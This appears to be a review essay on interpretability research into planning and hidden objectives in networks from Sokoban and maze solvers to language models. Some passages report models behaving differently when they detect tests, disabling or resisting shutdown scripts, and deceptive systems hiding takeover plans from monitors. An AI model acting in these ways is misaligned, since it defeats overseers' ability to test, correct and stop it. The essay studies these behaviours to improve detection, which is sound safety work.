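In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible. The levels were 10 by 10 squares with four boxes and four targets. The network has 1.29 million weights and carries activations over from one move to the next. Its training rewards were +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step.

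There were signs that the network had learned a planning routine, though nobody had built one into it. Guez and colleagues, who introduced this design in 2019, found that it solves more levels when it can process the opening picture several times before moving. In a replication, six of these extra "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran this replication and then examined the network's internals. They distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A system could have a plan without a search, for instance by making one guess and gradually improving it.

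Their main probe predicts, for each square of the grid, which way a box will next move from that square, if one ever does. To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the activations just enough to make the probe report a different direction, and checked whether the network's action changed to match. They did the same for three other facts:

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, %) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
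|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The network tends not to follow an edit that would get a box stuck, so the best-case column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without getting one stuck.

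The box probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Together with the edits, this is good evidence that the network contains a plan and acts on it. The evidence for a separately stored goal is much weaker. The probe for the next target was the least accurate of the four, and edits made with it had the least effect. The network might hold the next target in a form this probe can't read, or it might not use such a variable and instead run its plan up to the target one square at a time.

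Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network evaluates outcomes. A probe for the value of each plan failed. The amount of thinking the network needed for a level didn't correlate with the amount of work A*, a standard search algorithm, would need to solve it. They saw the network replace one plan with another, but found no competing plans held at the same time and no mechanism for choosing between them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't perform an explicit search.

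Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The box probe's F1 score improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. So the network was computing something that takes several steps, which would fit either a search or the gradual repair of a single plan.

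At around the same time, Thomas Bush and colleagues found the same kind of plan using 200 handmade levels (*Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, 2025). Taufeeque and colleagues adapted part of their probe design from Bush and colleagues, and Garriga-Alonso worked on both projects. He told Filan that if someone writes an entirely new plan into the network's activations, the agent will carry it out. Bush and colleagues suggested, from examples of how plans form, that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, but they had not traced this search through the weights.

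### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network and did trace it through the weights. They found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels that persist between moves, each laid out like the game board, and they call 59 of these path channels. In a path channel for "right", a high activation on a square means that a box there (or the agent, in some channels) will later move right.

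Taufeeque and colleagues tested this classification by erasing what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and letting the network recompute it from the last picture alone. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Directly editing the channels for box moves changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent's own moves, the rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. They think the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

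They then worked out how the network builds a route. The first layers put activation on a few squares around each box and each target. Small grids of weights, which they call plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which the same kernels carry back along a fragment, erasing the fragment so that another route can replace it. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally wins within a couple of moves, but when the researchers removed the weights connecting the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

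This understanding helped fix a failure on a larger board. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on a 40-by-40 level its plans faded before they were complete. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 let it hold longer routes and solve the level. The same kernels and the same competition between directions appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues an objective through its own internal search. They argue that activation in the path channels works as a value function, which rates actions by how well they will turn out. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along the route, and the network chooses the option with the stronger activation.

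This reverses the earlier low-confidence finding about the same network, but how convincing it is depends on how many parts of the definition of search one requires. The network maintains several routes at once, its kernels encode where each move leads, and it selects between routes. But its activations don't rate outcomes very well. Each step is penalised by 0.1 in training, so a proper rating would be lower for longer routes, and the network's isn't. The network usually takes the shorter route because route fragments grow at a fixed pace and those of the shorter route join up first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

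The network behaves as if it prefers short solutions, but this behaviour comes from the speed at which routes grow, not from a stored value. An overseer trying to detect the agent's objective could find the path channels, correctly identify them as what drives the agent's choices, and read their values. The overseer would then know the agent's next moves but miss its reliable tendency to choose short solutions.

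The main objective, getting boxes onto targets, isn't in the path channels either. It seems to be in the weights that start routes at target squares and stop them there. Eight channels mostly track where the targets, boxes and agent are. They are among the 37 whose erasure did little damage, but that test removed only their memory, and the targets appear again in every picture the network receives. A more direct test would be to change the weights that start routes so that routes grow backward from another kind of square, and see whether the agent delivers boxes there. That would be retargeting in roughly Wentworth's sense. The edits in both studies changed the route or how far a plan could reach, but didn't replace the objective.

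### Chess networks and maze transformers

Researchers have found other parts of planning in networks that play chess or solve mazes. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network* (2024), found signs that Leela Chess Zero uses information about later moves to choose its next one. This finding doesn't show how the network ranks the outcomes those moves could lead to.

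Chess is also a poor test of objective detection, because the rules fix the aim and everyone knows it. A tool could report that any competent chess network is trying to win, and be right, without examining the network. The suggestion under Jose's post to vary the rules was therefore a good one.

Research on transformers (the design behind language models) that solve mazes has mostly found internal maps of the maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reported in 2023 that these networks represent their mazes in a linearly structured way. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and describes networks in which the activations at a single token encode which squares connect to which, and certain attention heads follow those connections. It also reports that Spies and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to show that such transformers build causal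 models of the maze, meaning that the network's behaviour depends on its internal map. In the formula for search, this is evidence about f, the system's knowledge of what leads where. It is little evidence about U, because a network would need the same map whatever its goal.

### A maze solver that resists the usual tools

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports the least encouraging results for detection tools. The network it studies has 27 million weights and solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states, a low-level one that changes several times per cycle and a high-level one that changes once per cycle. For mazes, the network receives a 30-by-30 grid with the walls, start and goal marked, and fills in a path. It is more a solver than an agent, because it learned from correct solutions and never moves through the maze.

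They first set each state to zero throughout the computation. Zeroing the high-level state lowered the share of mazes with a valid path by 32.5 percentage points, and zeroing the low-level state lowered it by 8.5. They then replaced each state with the corresponding state from a different maze. From the fourth step onwards, replacing the low-level state lowered the share by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it lowered the share by 26 points. They conclude that the low-level state holds the path while the network is computing it, and that the high-level state matters most when the network produces its answer.

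This is evidence that the network stores a route in an identifiable place, but the place varies by task. In a version of the network trained on Sudoku, the developing solution was in the high-level state. A researcher guided by the Sudoku result would have looked for the maze route in the wrong state, even though the two networks have the same design.

Rodrigues and Kang also found what looks like an evaluation. A probe on the high-level state predicted whether the path was valid with 95.7% accuracy, and one on the low-level state did so with 92.1% accuracy. But removing the direction in the activations that each probe relied on changed performance about as much as removing a random direction. So the network's states contain information about whether its path is valid, but there is no sign that the network uses the part the probes found to choose or correct a path. An overseer who saw only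 the probe results could easily have concluded that the network evaluates its own plans.

Sparse autoencoders didn't isolate the important parts either. On mazes, deleting the 50 most strongly active features lowered the rate of valid paths by 2.99 points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the computation is spread across the whole state. They acknowledge that activation strength may be a bad way to rank features, in which case a better ranking might still find a small set that matters. They rule out an approximation in how the network is normally trained as the explanation. On Sudoku, a version trained without the approximation lost far more accuracy when features were deleted, but the loss was nearly the same for the top 50 (29.64%) as for a random 50 (29.63%).

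### Whether there is a common form to look for

Garriga-Alonso began with an idea for a general tool. He told Filan that a planning system must end up with a number for each possible future and act on the largest, even if nobody can understand how an advanced AI represents those futures. Researchers could look for places in a network where the largest of several numbers decides what happens. If they catalogued thousands of these places, they might learn when the system expects a large reward, or set the numbers to zero to block long-term goals.

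The small networks offer only weak evidence of a search for a goal. The Sokoban network comes closest, since the stronger of two activations decides where a box goes. But these activations only compare directions on a single square and don't measure how good the resulting future would be. A tool that listed every such comparison would still need a way to determine what they achieve together. Dead-end filling involves no such comparison. In the hierarchical network, nobody has found a compact set of features that makes the selection.

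Filan also objected that picking the highest-scoring action doesn't imply a long-term goal. A system could score its actions by whether they involve waving its left arm. Garriga-Alonso guessed that networks would handle such short-term aims through stored skills and use explicit comparison only for longer-term ones. By the time of the interview he had a more basic doubt, because an AI that hides its intentions might need only a short chain of reasoning, roughly "if I don't look aligned, I won't get what I want", and no careful comparison of futures. Filan replied that getting around human safeguards after deployment could still take a lot of planning, and Garriga-Alonso agreed. He concluded that his first picture of planning had been wrong, but that planning was still worth studying.

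The same method works across these systems. Researchers guess what information a network must hold, look for it with probes or by eye, change it, and see whether behaviour changes. They found cheese locations in one network and a plan in another this way, and the method kept Rodrigues and Kang from mistaking information they could read from a network for a mechanism. It also transfers well between closely related networks. On the four retrained Sokoban networks, Taufeeque and colleagues could label channels automatically by how well each one predicts future moves. Earlier, they had found a plan that affects behaviour in a Sokoban network of a different, non-recurrent design.

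When the systems were less similar, each new network needed its own analysis. The results support a shared definition of target information better than a shared detector, and they don't show that trained systems generally keep an objective in a separate part that a tool could learn to recognise. The researchers also had unusual help from the layout of the board games and mazes. In the Sokoban network and the cheese-seeking mouse, activations keep that layout, so a plan or a target shows up on the square where it belongs, and a person can often spot it. Researchers don't have this help with a language model, because its activations don't correspond to squares on a board.

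## Which interpretability methods have already moved from small models to large ones

Researchers have moved several interpretability methods from small networks to large language models. How well those methods worked on the larger models is some of the most direct evidence on whether a tool for toy optimizers could also work on them.

### Steering

Steering has moved the furthest with the fewest changes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made vectors for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in the same way as Mini and colleagues made the mouse's cheese vector, but from a pair of prompts instead of a pair of mazes. If h₊ stands for the activations at some layer for the prompt "Love", and h₋ for those for "Hate", the steered model replaces its activations h on a new text with

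h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where c sets the strength. The model then completes the rest of its computation as usual.

The method carried over to GPT-2-XL but its settings didn't, so Turner and colleagues had to find a suitable layer and strength by trial and choose where in the text to add the vector. Adding a vector for weddings at the sixth layer raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Vectors for most other topics raised the share of on-topic continuations by 5 to 20%, and the one for art did worse.

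They also tried to make two larger models less toxic. On OPT, with 6.7 billion weights, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became noticeably less fluent. On an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the score fell from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency. These effects are small compared with the wedding result, but toxicity is a different and probably harder target, so the comparison doesn't show that steering weakens as models grow.

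In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples with and without a behaviour, such as made-up and factual answers, because a single pair of prompts also differs in many incidental ways. They then added the average to the model's activations at every position after the user's prompt.

The best-known use of a steering vector on a frontier model was in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a vector for awareness of being evaluated.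 When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

Google DeepMind acknowledges an obvious confound in this result. The vector might contain something related to misalignment as well as test awareness, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened. Even so, a procedure that researchers had tried on a simulated maze-solving mouse helped to repair a safety test on one of the most capable models of its time.

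As steering moved from small models to large ones, researchers steered different things. Turner called the cheese and corner vectors "motivational vectors" because they changed where the mouse went. The vectors in language models mostly changed topic, tone or style. The one in Sonnet 4.5 concerned the model's situation ("this is a test"), much as the cheese vector seems to have represented "there is cheese here". After removing the Sonnet 4.5 vector, testers could watch what the model did when it was less aware of the test, but they couldn't identify from the vector what the model was trying to achieve.

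### Sparse autoencoders

Steering needs somebody to name a concept and write prompts that differ in it. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way around this. In one common design, the autoencoder turns activations x into features z, of which only the k largest stay active, and then into a reconstruction x̂:

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

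Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders. They report that the method still worked when researchers scaled it up to frontier models, and that new designs reduced the reconstruction error. By these measures the move succeeded, but each new model needs its own autoencoder, and researchers have to work out again what the features represent. Some reconstruction error also remains. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones missed, which suggests that some of what an autoencoder leaves out is meaningful.

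The team got disappointing results when it tried to use the features. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, presumably because it would rely on the concept itself and less on accidents of the training examples. It mostly didn't, though the team mentions one study in which autoencoder features made better classifiers for personal information, except on data that was only in English. Results on making models forget things were similarly poor, and in the Sonnet 4.5 audit autoencoders did no better than the simple steering vector. The failure on unfamiliar data matters most for detecting objectives, since a detector has to work in situations its makers haven't seen.

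The team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as language models' representations of whether they know facts about a person or thing. They advise using autoencoders for exploration, then building a dataset and a simpler tool once researchers have a definite concept to study. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) likewise notes that not all of an autoencoder's features are interpretable and actionable, and suggests that researchers might do better to query and edit models in ordinary language.

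### Back to a small optimizer

Autoencoders have also moved from large models to small ones. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) trained a transformer to solve this problem on maps of 100 cities, penalizing it for the length of the finished route. Its routes were about 99% optimal. They then trained an autoencoder on activations for 100,000 maps, taken from the part of the network that processes the map, before the part that selects the next city.

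This network is close to an ideal test case for objective detection because it is small and competent, and its training objective is known. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. To interpret a feature, Narad and colleagues overlaid ten maps and coloured each city by how strongly the feature responded to it. Some features picked out cities on the outer edge of the map, some picked out dense clusters, and others divided the map along a line or curve.

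These features describe the map. None of the features Narad and colleagues report represents the length of the route, or one route being better than another. That is weak evidence that the network has no such feature, since nobody looked for one or examined the part of the network that chooses cities. The network also may not need to represent a route's length, because it always takes the highest-scoring next city and doesn't compare finished routes. Narad and colleagues call their analysis primarily correlational and haven't yet tested whether changing a feature changes the route. A better test of objective detection would be to train a second network to make its routes as long as possible and see which features differ between the two. Features for edges and clusters would probably appear in both.

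### Circuit analysis

Circuit analysis is more ambitious because it tries to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour and explain how they produce it together. A much-studied example from 2022 is the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small is a language model with about a hundred million weights, and the circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads. The circuit explains why the model assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why those two names are candidates in the first place.

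Lieberum and colleagues' *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and similar techniques worked at this size and found a small set of components that produce the letter. The ability to explain those components carried over less well. Some attention heads seemed to track an answer's place in the list, which explained the model's behaviour well when the answers were labelled A to D but only partly when the labels were random letters.

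*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao, describes two directions that research has since taken. Gao and his colleagues train new language models to be easy to interpret, and can explain behaviours about as complex as the Mary-and-John one with half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a single attention head in the 2022 circuit has 64 channels). But the explanations are this simple because the models were changed, and Gao accepts that the approach can't itself scale to frontier models. The other direction, Anthropic's circuit tracing, does run on frontier models, though Gao thinks it is less rigorous. It uses tools related to the sparse autoencoder to approximate how features in earlier layers affect later ones. Google DeepMind credits this kind of tool with the discovery that language models sometimes plan ahead.

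Full explanations remain out of reach even for networks far smaller than a maze solver. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of tiny networks that researchers at ARC, a theoretical alignment group, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In one of these networks, two neurons keep track of the largest number so far. With each new number x, they update roughly as follows:

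n₂ ← max(0, n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← max(0, x − n₂ − n₄)

Both neurons start at zero, and both updates use the old values. On the list 3, 5, 4, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The first neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, and the second holds how much the latest number exceeds it. Other neurons use these two to compute the largest number with one entry left out, which is the second-largest value when the omitted entry is the largest.

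The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. They still don't fully understand the trained network, which has 16 neurons. Apart from five of these, most are too densely connected for this kind of analysis.

Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by running it on random lists with the same amount of computing. The researchers managed this easily for a network with 10 weights and roughly for one with 32, but not for this one, which has 432. An overseer who only wants to know a network's objective may not need such a complete explanation, but a partial one may miss a second mechanism, like the mouse's undiscovered cheese circuits.

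### What the record shows

Researchers disagree about what this record implies. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early case against most hopes for the field in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that interpretability mostly explains things researchers have already found by other means. For example, researchers measuring performance during training noticed that language models suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences, then used interpretability to identify the attention heads involved. He therefore considers interpretability a poor guide to what future systems will do.

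He mainly criticised the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a system whose goal is to use guns or to one that recognises them in order to warn people. A system's danger depends on how its parts interact with each other and with the outside world. He also quoted Hubinger's argument that a deceptive system needn't be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. It might start planning to seize power only once it has the chance. Before then, an overseer could search thoroughly for target information about the takeover and find none.

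Segerie was more positive about the maze work. He thought it promising to look for the part of a network that sets its motivation, since this wouldn't require understanding everything else. But he doubted that steering vectors add much to careful prompting, or that anyone could rely on them against deception. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, steering exposed behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, which is some evidence that it does add to prompting. The audit doesn't show that steering is reliable against deception, because a model that recognises tests is easier to catch than one that also hides its aims from tools that read its activations.

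In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks. They now choose a measurable task on current models that stands in for a safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge a tool by whether it helps with that task. Autoencoders had scored well on reconstruction for months, but the team learned how useful they were only by trying them on practical tasks.

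*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves toy models and very small language models out of its list of good places to explore, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The team doesn't rule them out, but wants a more convincing reason to use them. The team adds that most of what researchers learn about any model far from future systems is useful mainly as evidence about which methods work. On that view, the maze experiments were worth doing as an early test of steering, and what they revealed about that particular model matters much less.

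Gao instead wants knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which will probably look very different from current ones. Like Mayer with the sorting program, he wants to know why a method works, not just that it has worked, but nobody yet understands a large model in that way. A commenter replied that no person could keep all the details of an AI system in mind, and that models often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experimental results harder to interpret. The same commenter still thought that many of the ambitious approaches were more likely to carry over to very different systems.

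Google DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models if they arrive soon. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how different future systems will be, which we can't determine from the history of these methods. Every large model in that history is a transformer trained to predict text, so even a method that moved from GPT-2-XL to Claude moved between models that differ much more in size than in kind. Steering is the only method that has clearly moved from a maze-navigating network to a language model.

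*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes resolving the dispute by training AI assistants to do the interpreting. In its main example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, and developers could repeat the training for each new model. But the assistant learns from behaviour the model has already shown, so it has no obvious source of correct answers about an objective the model hasn't yet acted on.

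The argument continued into 2026. ARC's researchers think that the ambitious side of the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, concedes that slow work on pure understanding is hard to justify when time seems short, but objects to measuring progress by results on chosen tasks. Google DeepMind's team had itself warned that a tool can do well on a task without solving the problem behind it. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only if it openly considers lying, and so misses one that deceives strategically.

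### Concepts or objectives

In large models, these methods have mostly found concepts, directions in the activations and mechanisms for narrow skills. The main exception is a case where auditors used a sparse autoencoder to help find a goal that other researchers had planted in a model.

Google DeepMind's team investigated a real question about a model's objective without needing a white-box tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and found that it seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

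This test works like moving the coin in CoinRun. It was quick and convincing, but it depended on the model's written reasoning reflecting its actual reasoning, and on the model not treating the new prompt as a test. It also didn't explain the behaviour of other models. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The Google DeepMind team couldn't investigate because those models aren't open to outsiders. They guessed that models trained specially for coding treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

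## What changes when the agent is a language model

A language model can also navigate a maze, which allows a fairly direct comparison with the mouse. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the model's own position. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. The model could see the whole grid, and for each move it wrote out some reasoning and then gave a direction.

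The model usually went to the goal. In open grids it always chose a move on a shortest route, and in the most maze-like ones it did so about two-thirds of the time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the start with the goal. Unlike the mouse, the model had no obvious tendency to head for a particular corner.

### The goal is in the prompt

Training fixed the mouse's goals in its weights, but GPT-OSS-20B goes to the square marked G because the prompt tells it to. With a different prompt, the same model would go somewhere else without any change to its weights. Comparing weights before and after further training, as Jose tried to do, can't reveal a goal that comes from the prompt.

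Detecting a goal stated in the prompt is also less useful, because an overseer can read the prompt. Locating that goal in the activations shows that the model has taken in its instructions. An overseer needs a way to find goals that the prompt doesn't mention, or that the model pursues despite the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues report a hint of one. In some grids a locked door blocked the route, and the model always fetched the key needed to open it. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

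They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and doesn't always suppress this association when the prompt sets a different goal. But their prompt explains at length that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, and it reports at every move whether the model is carrying one. A model that follows instructions too closely might go for the key for that reason alone. Replacing "key" with an invented word while keeping the instructions would help separate the two explanations. The researchers noticed the tendency to go for keys by watching the model's moves, and didn't look for it in the activations.

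### Activations without a picture

The activations in the mouse's network are laid out like the maze, whereas GPT-OSS-20B represents each token at each layer as a list of 2,880 numbers. Arghal and colleagues recorded these lists at the last few tokens before the model began reasoning, which are formatting markers and not part of the grid. They then trained probes to predict what is on a square from one of these lists and the square's coordinates.

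The better probe, a small neural network, was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. Depending on grid size, it labelled the goal's square correctly in 83 to 99% of cases, but it also labelled several nearby squares as the goal. Its best guess at the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. The map it recovered was therefore imprecise, but it showed roughly where the agent and the goal were.

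A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, was right 39.1% of the time on the 11-by-11 grids. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the test can't show that. If h is the list of activations and (x, y) is the square in question, a linear probe scores each possible label as

w·h + ax + by + c

where w, a, b and c are fixed for that label. A change in h raises or lowers the score for "goal" on every square alike, and can't shift it from one square to another. The probe would therefore do badly however simply the model stored the goal's location. A fairer test would be a linear probe that predicts the goal's coordinates directly, like one of those Colognese and Jose used on the mouse. The answer matters because it is easier to steer something that the model stores linearly.

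The researchers also used probes to estimate the model's distance from the goal, which is the closest thing in this task to a search's scoring function. The estimates were off by about three steps on average and explained less than half of the variation in distance.

To test whether the model uses this information, they made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal move. They copied activations from a run on one grid into a run on the other, at the grid tokens or the tokens just before or after the reasoning. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer.

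In the mouse's network, changing a single activation was often enough to redirect the mouse. The design of the networks probably explains part of the difference. Everything the mouse's network computes later passes through the layer that Mini and colleagues edited. A language model can draw on earlier tokens, so a fact that researchers change in one place may remain in another. One such place is the model's written reasoning, which probably already contains the move by the time the model answers.

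Copying at all layers succeeds, but it doesn't locate the goal within the model. Replacing everything the model computed at the grid tokens is close to showing it the other grid, and replacing everything at the last token before the answer is close to pasting in the other answer. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

### What internals add to behavioural measures

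Some researchers measure how goal-directed an agent is from its behaviour alone. According to Arghal and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how well an agent's actions can be predicted by assuming that it maximises some utility function. Everitt and colleagues (2025) account for an agent's abilities, so that a weak agent making full use of them doesn't count as aimless. They found that goal-directedness in language models differs from performance and generalises across tasks.

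Such measures can miss mistaken beliefs. An agent whose internal map puts the goal two squares too far left will make some wrong moves even though it is pursuing the goal. Bellot and colleagues (2025) proved that differences between an agent's world model and the world strictly limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals from its behaviour.

To check for this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves at each step on the map their probe had decoded and compared them with the model's actual move. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in sparser ones. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

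This is a good idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. If the model acts on the decoded map, we would expect the second figure to be higher. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the comparison is unfair because the probe has to place the goal and the agent in one square each. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, more of the moves were optimal on the decoded maps than on the real grid. But allowing more candidates makes more moves count as optimal, so some improvement was inevitable. Repeating the analysis with randomly placed candidates would show how much of the improvement reflects the model's internal map.

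### Planning in written reasoning

A language model can do much of its planning in text, whereas the mouse does all its computation in its activations. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) asked models for the shortest path through 100 mazes shown as pictures. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them without reasoning first, and eight of those had few or no walls. With medium reasoning effort, it solved 96. The models typically copied the picture into a text grid and explored routes one step at a time in words. They still did this when the prompt told them not to. On ten harder mazes of 20 by 20 squares, GPT-5.5 hit its token limit and solved only four.

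Li and colleagues saw a similar dependence on written reasoning in mazes described in text. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost no 5-by-5 mazes when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, and 78% when it did. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5-by-5 mazes when given a list of connected squares, but 34% when given a grid of characters. The model evidently doesn't turn both descriptions into the same internal map, so a probe that finds the goal in one format might fail in the other.

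Written reasoning helps an overseer because text is much easier to read than activations, as long as it reflects what the model is actually doing. It also makes the result of a white-box check depend on when someone runs it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, and the goal became harder to locate, but the next move became easier to predict. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the model's upcoming moves from its activations, and it got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. For plans of five moves or more, the decoder did better with activations from before the reasoning, though it got all five moves right in only 7.3% of cases.

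Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to selecting its next action. If so, an overseer who checks just before the model acts, which seems the natural time, will find the target harder to read than when reasoning began.

Neither decoding result is very strong. The decoder got five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But a decoder that picked up only the goal's rough direction would also beat random guessing easily, because an agent heading for a goal doesn't move at random. The decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning. By then the move is almost fixed, so letting the model answer would reveal it nearly every time.

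### A planned rhyme

Language models also do some planning that they don't write down. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the last word and helped shape the words leading up to it. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and in "jaguar" when they instead suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it".

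The planned word nearly meets Colognese and Jose's definition of an internal objective, since the model represents it before the outcome and uses it to choose words that lead there. But it lasts for only one line, and the edits show that it depends on another criterion, because the model found a different rhyme when "rabbit" was removed. The rhyme feature explains why "rabbit" was a suitable target. The goal of rhyming is also temporary, since the model adopted it because the prompt set up a couplet.

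*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that showing a model plans requires finding a representation that causes it to produce a particular word later (forward planning) and to write a context that fits that word (backward planning). For example, the model might write "an" instead of "a" because the next word will be "accountant". Predicting a future word from activations isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan.

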